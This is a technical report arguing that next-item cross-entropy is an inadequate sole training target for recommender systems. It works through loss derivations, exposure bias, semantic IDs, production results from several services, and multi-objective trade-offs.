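# Why next-item cross-entropy is an inadequate training target for recommender systems

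## How next-item recommenders are trained

A recommender system picks a few items from a large catalogue to show a particular user, such as videos on YouTube, podcasts on Spotify, or products in a shop's app. Many engineers now train these systems the way they train language models. A next-item recommender learns by predicting the next item in a user's history, just as a language model learns by predicting the next word of a text. The usual training loss, next-item cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the item the user interacted with next.

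The operator of the service has a different goal from next-item prediction. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix ranking model meant to maximise members' expected long-term utility, a stand-in for satisfaction and retention, rather than short-term engagement alone. Cross-entropy scores only how well a model predicts what people will click, which is a separate problem from deciding what to show them.

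### One request and the log it leaves

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video service, receives more than 400,000 recommendation requests a second and has less than half a second to answer each, according to the OneRec Team's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). A large model cannot score billions of videos one by one in that time, so most services work in stages. Fast retrieval models first select a shortlist from the catalogue, sometimes tens of thousands of items long. A ranking model then scores each candidate more carefully, typically by estimating how likely the user is to click, finish or like it. Re-ranking turns the scored list into a page by dropping near-duplicates, mixing kinds of content and applying the operator's rules. A next-item model can do any of these jobs. YouTube and Spotify use one for retrieval and Netflix uses one for ranking, while Kuaishou's OneRec replaces all the stages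 and generates the recommended videos directly.

Together, the stages form a policy, written π, which gives the probability of showing each item in each user context. The context is what the system knows when it makes a recommendation, such as the user's history, device and time of day. An exposure occurs when the system shows an item to a user, whether or not the user responds. Engagement means the responses recorded during use, such as clicks, watch time, likes, saves and purchases. Retention is whether and how often a user comes back over the following days or weeks. Operators also have business constraints, which recommendations must meet regardless of what they earn. Examples include a cap on advertisements, a quota for new titles, and a ban on a film in countries where the service has no licence.

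A complete log would hold one row per exposure, with the user's response or the lack of one. Meta keeps something close to this. Zhai, Liao and colleagues (*Actions Speak Louder than Words*, 2024) arrange each user's history as an alternating series of items shown and actions taken, with "skip" among the actions. Training sets for next-item models often keep only the items the user acted on, in chronological order. They omit items the user saw and ignored, as well as items the system never showed, for which no log could hold a response. Xin, Arapakis and colleagues (*Self-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems*, 2020) observe that a model trained on such data does not learn what the user dislikes. Academic datasets can be even cruder. Kang and McAuley (*Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation*, 2018) count any review or rating as an interaction, so a one-star review is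 as much a training target as a five-star one.

### The loss

Let $x$ be the context, $i$ an item in the catalogue, and $s_\theta(i,x)$ the score that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives the item. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, and the loss averages over $N$ logged examples, each a context $x_n$ with the item $y_n$ that came next:

$$p_\theta(i \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_\theta(i,x)}}{\sum_j e^{s_\theta(j,x)}}, \qquad L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_n \mid x_n).$$

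Suppose a user has watched two cookery videos and a match report, and the catalogue offers three candidates for what comes next.

| Candidate | Score | Probability | Loss if the user picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking lesson | 2.0 | 0.665 | 0.41 |
| Football clip | 1.0 | 0.245 | 1.41 |
| Documentary | 0.0 | 0.090 | 2.41 |

The user picks the football clip, so the loss is −ln 0.245, or 1.41. The derivative of the loss with respect to an item's score is the item's probability, minus one if the user picked that item: +0.665 for the cooking lesson, −0.755 for the football clip and +0.090 for the documentary. A gradient descent step therefore raises the football clip's score and lowers the other two, the cooking lesson's most. The cooking lesson's score falls by the same amount whether the user scrolled past it or never had it on the screen.

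One user's history yields many training examples. Kang and McAuley give the model a user's sequence and train it to output the same sequence shifted by one place, so it learns to predict each item after the first from the items before it.

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole catalogue, so it takes a lot of computation when the catalogue is large. Large catalogues also need a lot of storage. Zhai and colleagues estimate that ten billion items with 512 learned numbers each need 60 terabytes of memory, including what the training algorithm stores alongside those numbers. Kang and McAuley avoided the sum by training the model to distinguish the true next item from one randomly drawn item at each step. Their loss, binary cross-entropy, is related to the softmax loss but needs less computation. Netflix can normally compute the full softmax over its catalogue, but services with billions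 of items mostly use other methods.

### Semantic IDs

Traditional systems name items by arbitrary integers, such as book 892 or film 4200. Li, Salah and colleagues (2026) point out in *IDs That Mean Something*, a tutorial on semantic IDs, that such a number carries no information about the item, so a model can't use it to link the item to similar ones and must learn about each new item from scratch. A semantic ID is a short sequence of learned tokens that names an item, so a model can generate it token by token as it would a word. Rajput, Mehta and colleagues (2023) introduced the use of semantic IDs to generate recommendations in *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval*. In their scheme, an item with the ID (10, 21, 35) should resemble (10, 21, 40) more than (10, 23, 32), because it shares its first two tokens with the former and only its first with the latter.

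D'Amico, De Nadai and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify*, build each podcast episode's ID from its title and description, which a text encoder turns into a vector. They find the nearest of 256 reference vectors and use its number as the first token. They then subtract that reference vector, match the remainder to the nearest vector in a second set of 256, and repeat until they have four tokens, such as 13, 65, 188, 7. Early tokens capture the broad topic and later ones the detail. Adding only 1,024 tokens to the language model's vocabulary allows about 4.3 billion different IDs, because each of the four positions has 256 options. Two items can still get the same sequence, so Rajput and colleagues append one more token to separate them.

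With an item written as tokens $t_1, \dots, t_m$, the chain rule of probability splits its loss into a sum:

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(t_k \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1}).$$

If the football clip has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7, the product is 0.245. The token losses, 0.69, 0.36 and 0.36, again add up to 1.41. Representing items as tokens therefore leaves the objective unchanged, provided each item has its own ID. Each softmax takes less computation because it now runs over only a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. A model can also generate a sequence that belongs to no item, though *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) reports that this happened at YouTube in fewer than 5% of cases after fine-tuning.

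### From research datasets to production

Kang and McAuley's SASRec applied self-attention, from the transformer architecture behind today's language models, to sequences of items. On shopping, game and film data, it placed the true next item in the top ten 6.9% more often on average than the strongest earlier method. In 2023, TIGER, by Rajput and colleagues, added semantic IDs. It was still small-scale, with about 13 million parameters and data from public Amazon reviews.

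Meta's 2024 HSTU-based recommender had 1.5 trillion parameters and ran on services with billions of users. Zhai and colleagues report that its ranking version, which predicts how a user will respond to a given item, raised their main engagement measure by 12.4% in randomized online tests. This gain is often credited to next-item training, but only the retrieval version predicts the next item. That version raised the same measure by 6.2% when added as a source of candidates.

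Production systems followed quickly. OneRec took over about a quarter of requests in Kuaishou's main settings and raised time spent by 0.54% in the main app and 1.24% in its Lite version. YouTube's PLUM adds learned semantic IDs to Google's Gemini language model. When He and colleagues added PLUM's candidates to the existing pool, views rose by 0.80% for long videos and 0.39% for short ones, compared with a control that gave the same number of extra places to the best existing retrieval model. At Spotify, D'Amico and colleagues measured up to 14.3% more discovery of new shows. Netflix's GenRec doesn't use semantic IDs. It represents the member's history as text and scores the whole catalogue in one pass. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *GenRec* that an unrelated system of the same name at the Chinese retailer JD.com increased clicks by 9.5% and transactions by 8.7% over a month.

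Engineers have good reasons to like the target. It needs no manual labelling because the next item in each history serves as the label, which is why Xin and colleagues call it "self-supervised". It also gives a training signal at every step of every history. Kuaishou's pipeline processes about 18 billion samples a day, each with three tokens to predict. A target such as retention would give one noisy number per user after weeks.

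Next-item training also tends to improve predictably with scale, so a team can forecast the gain from more chips and easily justify the purchase to its managers. The *OneRec Technical Report* shows the loss falling steadily across four models from 15 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with most of the improvement in the first 10 billion samples. At Meta, Zhai and colleagues fitted a line to their retrieval results in which each tenfold increase in computing power raises the share of next items found in the top hundred by about 4.5 percentage points. At YouTube, the evaluation loss also fell predictably with compute before it began to flatten, although the largest model did not overtake the second largest within the available budget.

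### Offline accuracy metrics

Before an online test, engineers check a model against interactions they have held back. Kang and McAuley hide each user's last item and rank it against 100 random ones. He and colleagues train on seven days of YouTube data and test on the eighth. If the model places the hidden item at rank $r$, the standard scores are simple functions of $r$:

- Hit rate at K is the share of cases with $r \le K$. With one hidden item per user it equals recall at K.
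- NDCG at K (normalised discounted cumulative gain) gives $1/\log_2(r+1)$ when $r \le K$ and zero otherwise, so higher places earn more.
- MRR (mean reciprocal rank) is the average of $1/r$.

In the example, the football clip ranked second, which gives a hit at K = 2, an NDCG of 0.63 and a reciprocal rank of 0.5.

All of these metrics reward what the loss rewards, which is ranking the logged item highly. This link is provable for MRR. If an item at rank $r$ has probability $p$, then $r$ items, including itself, have probability at least $p$. Probabilities sum to one, so $1/r \ge p$. Averaging over the test set gives $\text{MRR} \ge e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the average loss on that set. Lowering the loss therefore raises the minimum possible MRR, and an average loss of 1.41 guarantees an MRR of at least 0.24. A good offline score confirms that the model predicts the log well, but it isn't separate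 evidence that showing people those items was a good idea. At Netflix, GenRec improved MRR by 1.6% over the production model, and a four-week test on about a tenth of traffic then found a small but statistically significant gain of 0.006% in the company's core online metric. The two percentages are on different scales, so their ratio means little, but only the online figure is evidence of progress toward what Netflix wants. Li, Salah and colleagues list evaluation beyond hit-rate metrics among the field's open problems.

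### The claim against cross-entropy

J(π) denotes the value of a policy, which is the average outcome the operator would get if the policy determined what users see. This report argues that cross-entropy on logged interactions is inadequate as the sole or final training target for an operator who wants balanced engagement, retention and respect for business constraints. "Inadequate" means that a model with unlimited data could reach the lowest possible loss and still give a policy that has a poor J(π) or breaks a constraint. Xin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that such a loss may not match aims like long-term engagement. The objections concern competing objectives, delayed outcomes, constraints, and logs that hold only what an earlier recommender showed.

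Next-item prediction is still useful for pre-training, the first and longest phase of learning. He et al. found that adding a phase of next-token training on watch histories and video descriptions before fine-tuning raised recall at 10 from 0.23 to 0.28 for a model that began as a language model, and from 0.19 to 0.27 for one that began from random parameters. Recall is itself a next-item score, so the result is evidence of how well the model learns about users and videos, but it doesn't settle what to train the model for afterwards.

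Meta, Kuaishou, YouTube, Spotify, Netflix and JD.com have all seen online gains from next-item recommenders, but none of them trains with plain cross-entropy alone on everything users did. Meta excludes items the user responded badly to from its retrieval model's targets. YouTube samples clicks according to a handcrafted reward, and Netflix weights its examples by the output of reward models. Spotify trains towards shows outside the listener's recent habits, JD.com aligns its model with signals of user preference, and Kuaishou adds reinforcement learning, which trains the model on scores for its own recommendations. The gains show that next-item models can win online tests once engineers have altered the target, but they are much weaker evidence that the unaltered loss is adequate.

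## What minimising cross-entropy recovers

A model with the lowest possible cross-entropy gives each item the probability that it comes next in the log. That probability combines how often the earlier recommender showed the item with how often people responded to it. It doesn't measure the value of showing the item.

### Deriving the minimiser

Let $q(a \mid x)$ be the true probability that item $a$ is the next logged interaction in context $x$. As the data grow, the average loss in that context approaches its expected value, which splits into two terms:

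$$-\sum_a q(a \mid x)\ln p_\theta(a \mid x) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_a q(a \mid x)\ln q(a \mid x)}_{\text{entropy}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_a q(a \mid x)\ln\frac{q(a \mid x)}{p_\theta(a \mid x)}}_{\text{KL divergence}}.$$

The entropy measures how unpredictable the next interaction is. It doesn't depend on the model, so training cannot reduce it. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, because $\ln z \le z - 1$ for every positive $z$, and therefore

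$$\sum_a q\ln\frac{p_\theta}{q} \;\le\; \sum_a q\left(\frac{p_\theta}{q} - 1\right) \;\le\; 0.$$

The left-hand side is minus the divergence, and it equals zero only when $p_\theta = q$ for every item, so $q$ is the only minimiser of the loss. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, review the general theory and show that a model that minimises the average loss over many contexts must match $q$ in practically every one. The result assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to represent $q$, and an optimiser that finds the minimum, and real training falls short on all three.

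What $q$ contains depends on how the log came about. Suppose the service shows one item at a time and the log keeps only the items people responded to. The logging policy shows item $a$ with probability $\mu(a \mid x)$, and the user then responds with probability $r(x,a)$. The item enters the log only if both things happen, which has probability $\mu(a \mid x)\,r(x,a)$. If the user ignores the item, the service shows another, and as long as the context stays the same, the odds do too. The next logged interaction therefore has the distribution

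$$q(a \mid x) = \frac{\mu(a \mid x)\,r(x,a)}{\sum_b \mu(b \mid x)\,r(x,b)}.$$

This is exposure times response, rescaled to sum to one. Liang and Vlassis (2022) derive the same product in *Local Policy Improvement for Recommender Systems* by treating recommendation as a decision. They weight each example's cross-entropy by the reward that followed, which gives a lower bound on the value of a policy. The policy that maximises this bound is proportional to $\mu$ times the expected reward. Ordinary next-item prediction is the special case in which the reward is one for an interaction and zero otherwise.

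Some training sets use every exposure as a target, including the ones users ignored. The user's response then drops out of the formula and the minimiser is $\mu$, so a perfectly trained model would copy the old recommender.

### A worked example

The example below uses invented numbers. A short-video app can show three items in some context, and its old recommender strongly favoured one of them. The last two columns give the average minutes watched per showing and the chance that the user returns the day after seeing the item.

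| Item | Exposure μ | Click chance if shown r | μ × r | Model's probability | Minutes per showing | Chance of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reposted viral clip | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.500 | 0.2 | 0.48 |
| B: long video | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.357 | 2.4 | 0.50 |
| C: new creator's clip | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.143 | 1.2 | 0.53 |

The products add up to 0.14, which is the old recommender's click rate, and dividing each product by 0.14 gives the model's probabilities. The model ranks A first and C last, the reverse of their order by click chance. People are a quarter as likely to click A as C, but A ranks higher because the old recommender showed it 14 times as often.

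How well the model does as a policy depends on how the service uses it. If the app samples items from the model's probabilities, it gets 0.179 clicks per showing, up from 0.14. Sampling can never do worse than the old policy on clicks. Writing $\bar r$ for the old click rate, the new one is

$$\sum_a q(a \mid x)\,r(x,a) = \frac{\sum_a \mu(a \mid x)\,r(x,a)^2}{\bar r} = \bar r + \frac{\mathrm{Var}_\mu(r)}{\bar r},$$

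and a variance is never negative. In the example it is 0.0054, which adds 0.039 to the old rate.

But generative recommenders usually search for the most likely items, whereas chatbots often sample for variety (Yu, Wang and colleagues, *APAO*, 2026). If the app always shows the model's top item, A, it gets 0.10 clicks per showing, which is worse than the recommender it replaced. Always showing C would give 0.40.

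An engineer looking at the held-out log would see no sign of trouble, because the model's loss is 0.99, the lowest possible. A rival model that gives A, B and C probabilities in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, exactly proportional to their click chances, has a loss of 1.50. This is worse than the 1.10 of a model that gives each item one third. The ranking metrics also favour the first model, since the hit rate at 1 is 0.50 with A on top and 0.14 with C on top. The engineer would therefore choose the first model, even though it gets only a quarter as many clicks as the rival.

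### Pages with several items

Most services show several items together, a set known as a slate. The user's choice then depends on the whole slate $S$. If $c(a \mid S, x)$ is the chance that the user picks item $a$ from it, the model learns

$$q(a \mid x) \;\propto\; \sum_{S \ni a} \mu(S \mid x)\,c(a \mid S, x).$$

Suppose the app in the example shows items in pairs, and users who click choose between the two in proportion to their click chances. B gets two thirds of the clicks when shown with A but only one third when shown with C. A log that records only the clicked items would make B look twice as attractive when shown with A, although B has not changed.

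Krause, Deriyeva and colleagues (2024), in *The Relevance of Item-Co-Exposure For Exposure Bias Mitigation*, measured this effect in an online study where each participant made 40 choices, each among four educational courses. The researchers then assembled training sets that differed only in which courses people had seen. Showing a few courses 3.2 times as often as the others led conventional models to rank them up to 17 places too high out of 50. Changing the popularity of the courses shown beside them moved their ranks by 8 to 10 places. The study was small, and the researchers picked the degree of over-exposure arbitrarily, so the numbers don't carry over to a real service, though the direction of the effect probably does.

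Models that accounted for the whole choice set had almost no bias of either kind. One of them, the multinomial logit, also uses a cross-entropy loss, but its softmax is over the items on the screen instead of the whole catalogue. To use it, a service has to log what people passed over as well as what they chose.

### Three quantities

Three quantities are easy to confuse because all of them can pass for "what the user wants". The chance that an item is the next interaction, $q(a \mid x)$, describes the log, including the habits of the old recommender. The chance of a response if the service shows the item, $r(x,a)$, describes how people react to it. The value of showing the item, $v(x,a)$, is the average outcome the operator would get from doing so, in whatever terms the operator cares about. Only the last appears in the value of a policy:

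$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,v(x,a).$$

In the invented example, A is the most likely next interaction, C is the most likely to get a click, and B brings the most minutes.

In *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019) distinguish what users click from what they like. They model the probability of a click as the probability that the user is exposed to the item times the item's relevance to that user. An item that the service shows constantly can therefore collect many clicks from people with little interest in it. Saito and colleagues conclude that even the usual offline metrics measure the wrong thing when computed from clicks, and they define versions based on relevance.

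*Adversarial Counterfactual Learning and Evaluation for Recommender System* (2020) points out that this decomposition assumes relevance is independent of exposure, given the recorded features. Suppose the old recommender had data on who followed C's genre and showed C only to those people, but the new model lacks that data. The click chance of 0.40 then describes only followers of the genre, and everyone else might click far less often. Exposure times response still gives the log, but the logged response rate no longer predicts what would happen if the service showed C more widely.

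A user's response to an item can also differ from the value of showing it. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which covers work on Kuaishou's system, argues that a business needs the incremental value of a recommendation, meaning what it adds to what would have happened anyway. A high predicted probability may only reflect habit or popularity. If a user was about to search for a clip, recommending it may get a click and add nothing. The incremental value can even be negative. In the example, the average chance of return under the old policy is 0.4875, and replacing a typical showing with A slightly lowers it, even though the model gives A the highest probability.

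### When the target would be enough

Picking the item with the highest $q$ would also maximise $J(\pi)$ if exposure were even, value equalled response, showing an item had no later effects and no business constraint were binding.

With even exposure, $\mu$ cancels out of the formula and $q$ is proportional to $r$. In the example, the model would learn 0.143, 0.286 and 0.571, and its top item would be C, the best choice for clicks. C would still come first under uneven exposure, as long as the old recommender showed A less than four times as often as C and B less than twice as often. It actually showed A 14 times as often and B 5 times as often. Making exposure even by showing items at random would also remove the problem of C's hidden fans. On a slate, the competition each item faces would have to be even as well.

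Value equals response when the operator wants only clicks. Ranking by response also works when value merely rises and falls with response, since only the order of the items matters. An operator who wants viewing time should show B, which averages 2.4 minutes per showing, but a model trained on evenly exposed clicks would still rank C first, which averages 1.2.

Today's recommendation can change whether the user returns and what they will want then. A loss that scores each interaction separately does not account for these effects. A rule may also forbid the most probable item or limit how often the service can show it. The best policy then depends on that rule, which the loss does not include.

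These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and there is a good case for the target even when they don't hold. Exposure in a real log is rarely as perverse as in the example. Engineers spent years tuning the old recommender to serve the operator, so its choices contain information about value and business rules that clicks lack. Copying those choices may work better than maximising the chance of a click. Liang and Vlassis argue for staying close to the logging policy on a similar premise, that earlier policies are usually decent and companies retrain often.

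This is a reason to expect next-item models to work tolerably well, but their quality in that case comes from the old recommender. Cross-entropy also reproduces the old recommender's mistakes, because a heavily promoted bad item and a heavily promoted good one look the same in the log if people click them equally often.

### The ceiling of the old recommender

In the *OneRec Technical Report*, Kuaishou's engineers make the stronger claim that next-token training only fits the distribution of items that the previous system showed users, which leaves the model "unable to break through the ceiling of traditional recommendations". They give this as their reason for adding reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues also describe next-token training as merely fitting what existing systems had shown.

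The claim is too strong if read literally. In the invented example, sampling from the perfectly trained model raises the click rate from 0.14 to 0.179, because multiplying by the response shifts probability towards items that people click. In Kuaishou's own tests, OneRec without reinforcement learning also beat the old system, by 6.32% on watch time and 1.66% on time spent in the app, when it generated 512 candidates per request. With only 32 candidates, watch time was still 1.62% higher, but time in the app was 0.10% lower. The model therefore wasn't limited to the old system's level on watch time. It is less clear how much of the gain came from the loss, because the gain grew with the number of candidates, which suggests that choosing among them contributed.

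The same tests also show that a gain on one measure doesn't guarantee gains on others. With 512 candidates, people viewed 15.54% fewer videos. The engineers caution that longer viewing with far fewer videos doesn't necessarily mean better recommendations.

The statement is more accurate if it says that training pulls the model towards past exposures. The model starts from what the old recommender chose, and users' responses correct that choice only in part, and not at all for items it never showed. In the example, the sampled policy gets 0.179 clicks per showing, which is better than the old policy but less than halfway from it to the best available one.

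Kuaishou also saw something like item A's advantage in practice. Its OneRec system gave much more exposure to clips from viral content farms, which mostly repackage other people's videos, unless the company filtered them out afterwards. Other parts of the system could have contributed, so this suggests but doesn't establish that the loss is the cause.

### Errors of fit

Other well-known problems keep a model or its search procedure from reproducing $q$ accurately. Better training or search can fix these, so they are weak arguments against the target itself.

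The most discussed problem affects models that generate semantic IDs. Instead of scoring every item, these models use beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of the most likely ID prefixes at each token. Dropping a prefix removes every item whose ID begins with it, as *Understanding Semantic IDs* (2026) explains. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Token Generation to Item Ranking* that beam search may fail to recover the model's exact ranking, even though the token probabilities contain it.

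Suppose the first token "cookery" has probability 0.60, spread evenly over three videos, and "sport" has 0.40, of which 0.35 belongs to a single match report. The match report is the most likely item, but beam search that keeps only one prefix will keep "cookery" and return a video whose probability is 0.20.

Yu and colleagues describe the mismatch with training precisely. For an item to rank in the top $K$ of the whole catalogue, only its total score matters:

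$$\operatorname{rank}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_\theta(y^t \mid y^{<t}, x)\Big) \le K.$$

Beam search of width $K$ finds an item only if the partial sum of its token log-probabilities ranks in the top $K$ among the remaining prefixes at every step. Cross-entropy adds up the token losses, so a strong later token can make up for a weak early one even if beam search has already discarded the item. Yu and colleagues add loss terms for the prefixes and give the weakest prefix the most weight. In an online test, this raised a click-through measure by 0.9%.

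During training, the model also always receives the correct earlier tokens, a practice called teacher forcing, so it is never trained to continue from its own mistakes. According to *PROMISE* (2026), one wrong early token can send the generated ID into an irrelevant part of the catalogue, where the model tends to fall back on popular items. Language-model researchers call this problem "exposure bias", but it is unrelated to which items the service showed users.

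Yao and Zhu (2026), in *Where Beam Search Loses Top-Ranked Items*, measured how many of a model's top-ranked items beam search misses. They trained TIGER models on three Amazon shopping datasets with two kinds of semantic ID, froze them, and compared beam search with exact scoring of every item. A beam of 50 found between 88% and 99% of the model's true top ten, and it dropped every missed item at the first token. Keeping 100 prefixes at the first step and fewer at later ones raised the share found to between 98% and almost 100% with the same overall budget.

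However, the repair barely improved prediction, since recovering the model's ranking almost perfectly helps little if that ranking is poor. In the setting where the original beam did worst, the repair raised the share of the model's true top ten that beam search found from 88.4% to 99.3%. The number of users whose actual next purchase was among the ten recommendations rose only from 659 to 677, out of 35,598.

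When a recommender generates item titles as ordinary text, cross-entropy also trains it to prefer titles that exist over titles that don't. *MSL* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separates this part of the loss from the part that teaches the model to prefer the right title over other real ones. The first part dominated the gradient, so training mostly taught the model to avoid invalid titles, which the service can block anyway. Leaving invalid tokens out of the softmax raised NDCG at 10 by 42.24% on average across four public datasets.

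That is a large improvement from a small change to the loss, which suggests that the target doesn't cause all of a next-item model's errors. But the improvement is in predicting the log. With no fitting error, the model in the invented example would output exactly 0.500, 0.357 and 0.143, and A would still come first.

Fitting errors can make the problem with the target worse. Yang and colleagues note that beam search tends to discard valuable items with low probabilities before anything has assessed their value. In the example, a beam width of two would never return C, so a later stage that scored items by their probability of a click could not choose it.

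### The objection from proper scoring rules

A statistician might object that log loss can't be a bad target because it is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. Waghmare and Ziegel list log loss among the standard examples, and the derivation above proves that it is strictly proper. The statistician would conclude that if the model learns the true probabilities, any bad recommendations must come from how the service uses them.

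The probabilities are true for the next interaction if the old recommender stays in use, but deploying the new model changes them. If the app always shows A, all logged interactions will be with A, instead of half. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out that the classical theory assumes a forecast has no influence on the event it describes. Their example is a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads governments to impose social distancing, which then keeps cases down. They also note that a forecast can be correct even if the outcome is undesirable.

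Their remedy is to make the forecast conditional on the action. A forecast of how many cases there will be with distancing, and how many without it, can be correct whatever the government does after reading it. For a recommender, the equivalent is to predict whether the user will click if the service shows item $a$. A model trained to do this with log loss on a record of all exposures, clicked or not, will recover $r$ instead of $q$ for the items the old system showed. If the service knows its exposure probabilities, it can also recover the ratios of the click chances by dividing $q$ by those probabilities. 0.500/0.70, 0.357/0.25 and 0.143/0.05 are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, the same as the click chances. The objection is therefore right that log loss doesn't cause the problem.

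Boeken and colleagues prove that classical scoring rules can fail to reward correct forecasts, even conditional ones, when the forecasts control what happens. One reason is that a forecaster can improve its score by steering towards outcomes that are easy to predict. In the example, a perfect forecaster of clicks has an expected log loss of 0.33 on A, which people nearly always ignore, and 0.67 on C, where the outcome is less certain. A system that chose its recommendations to minimise that loss would show A. Training on a fixed log avoids this, because the new model cannot influence what the old one showed.

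Even with a good forecast of clicks, the operator must still decide how many minutes a click is worth, which no scoring rule can determine. In the example, the forecast ranks C above B, but B yields twice as many minutes.

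## Several kinds of engagement and no weights between them

An operator choosing between item C's clicks and item B's viewing time in the invented example has to decide how much each is worth. Cross-entropy doesn't include this decision, but training on it still trades off one kind of engagement against another at a rate nobody chose.

### Objective vectors and the Pareto front

An operator with $m$ objectives can describe a policy by $m$ averages, which together form its objective vector:

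$$\mathbf{J}(\pi) = \big(J_1(\pi), \dots, J_m(\pi)\big), \qquad J_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,v_k(x,a).$$

Here $v_k(x,a)$ is the average amount of outcome $k$ that follows when the service shows item $a$. On average, always showing A gives 0.10 clicks and 0.2 minutes, always showing B gives 0.20 clicks and 2.4 minutes, and always showing C gives 0.40 clicks and 1.2 minutes.

One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the policies that no other policy dominates, so a policy on the front cannot gain on one objective without losing on another. In the example, the front contains always showing B, always showing C, and every mixture of the two. Any policy that sometimes shows A is not on the front, because replacing A with B or C would produce more clicks and more minutes.

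Sampling from the cross-entropy model's probabilities gives 0.179 clicks and 1.13 minutes per showing. Always showing C gives more of both, so the cross-entropy model is off the Pareto front too. An operator could reject it without deciding how to weigh minutes against clicks.

Choosing between B and C does require that decision. Scalarisation turns the objective vector into one number, usually by a weighted sum, $\sum_k w_k J_k(\pi)$. If a click counts as 1 and a minute as $w$, the items have these values:

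| Weight of a minute, w | A | B | C | Best item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | C |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.52 | C |
| 1/6 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.60 | B and C tie |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.40 | 1.00 | B |

C is best when $w$ is below 1/6, meaning the operator values a click at more than six minutes of viewing. Above 1/6, B is best. The log and the model's probabilities are the same in every row. More data about users wouldn't help, because $w$ depends on what the operator values.

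### The weights implicit in the log

Many logs record several kinds of event, such as clicks, likes and saves. Suppose every event becomes a training target. If $N_k$ of the $N$ events are of type $k$, and $L_k$ is the average loss on those events, then

$$L = \sum_k \frac{N_k}{N}\,L_k.$$

The weight of each event type is simply its share of the log. In terms of the minimiser, let $n_k(x,a)$ be the average number of type-$k$ events that follow a showing of item $a$. The model learns

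$$q(a \mid x) \;\propto\; \mu(a \mid x)\sum_k n_k(x,a),$$

in which every event counts as one, whatever it is worth to the operator.

Common events then outweigh rare ones. In one test in the *OneRec Technical Report*, Kuaishou's ranking model predicted that users would view 95% of the selected videos, like 4.3% of them and follow the creators of 1.8%. If a log recorded each response as a separate event, views would make up 94% of the targets. The imbalance is worse in logs that record an item only once, however many ways the user responded, because a like then adds no target beyond the view.

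The weights also change when the logging does. Suppose engineers add an event for every minute of playback, perhaps to diagnose stalled videos. A showing of B now produces 2.4 extra events on average, and a showing of A only 0.2. The minimiser moves from 0.500, 0.357 and 0.143 to 0.223, 0.691 and 0.085, so the model's top item changes from A to B even though users behave as before. Recording an event every ten seconds instead would have given viewing time six times the weight.

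Training on all logged interactions would also treat negative feedback as positive. If a user reported a video, for example, the model would learn to recommend more like it. Engineers can delete reports from the log, but then the reports have no effect on training, and most operators would want a report to count heavily against the video.

The log holds some trace of past weights, and a next-item model inherits that trace through $\mu$. But an operator who changes the weights today will train on a log that reflects the old ones.

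### Conflicts in production

This matters mainly because the same recommendations are not best for every objective. Kuaishou's engineers report hundreds of competing goals, which come from users, creators and the platform. They tested reinforcement learning that rewards only one of them, the predicted probability that the user will view the video, known as the view-through rate. The changes below are relative to Kuaishou's traditional recommender.

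| Candidates generated | Reinforcement learning | Watch time | Time in app | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | no | +1.62% | −0.10% | −4.18% |
| 32 | yes | +3.17% | +0.39% | −9.87% |
| 128 | no | +4.61% | +1.11% | −12.75% |
| 128 | yes | +5.22% | +1.49% | −15.06% |
| 512 | no | +6.32% | +1.66% | −15.54% |
| 512 | yes | +5.88% | +1.75% | −13.88% |

Every version raised watch time and lowered the number of videos viewed. In the 512-candidate version without reinforcement learning, people spent about a quarter longer on each video. The number of views fell partly because people who watch longer videos have time for fewer of them.

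Views fell by 4% to 16% even without the single reward, so the reward can't be the only cause. Adding it made the fall larger with 32 and 128 candidates but slightly smaller with 512. The model trained by cross-entropy alone had already shifted a long way towards fewer, longer views, although nobody had designed it to. The step that chose among the candidates may have caused part of this shift, as well as part of the gain in watch time.

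A second Kuaishou experiment shows how much engagement depends on the final choice among candidate videos. OneRec on its own roughly matched the old system on time spent in the main app and raised video views by 1.98%, but likes fell by 2.00%, follows by 2.88% and comments by 1.56%. When a reward model chose among OneRec's candidates, views rose by 2.52%, likes by 2.43%, follows by 3.24% and comments by 5.27%.

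Kuaishou's model for choosing videos to put in push notifications is closer to plain next-item training. In *HGenPush*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) first train it by cross-entropy on the notifications people clicked. They write that relying on clicks alone fails to capture quality and satisfaction and leads to clickbait. They don't measure clickbait directly, but they test a remedy that rewards or penalizes the model according to what people do after the click. A proper viewing adds 2 points and a like adds 1, while a very short viewing subtracts 2, a "dislike" 5 and a report 10.

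Compared with training on clicks only, this raised the forwarding rate by 7.57%, completed plays by 0.90% and likes by 0.75%. But the offline score, the share of test cases in which the clicked video was among the model's top hundred, fell slightly from 0.396 to 0.394.

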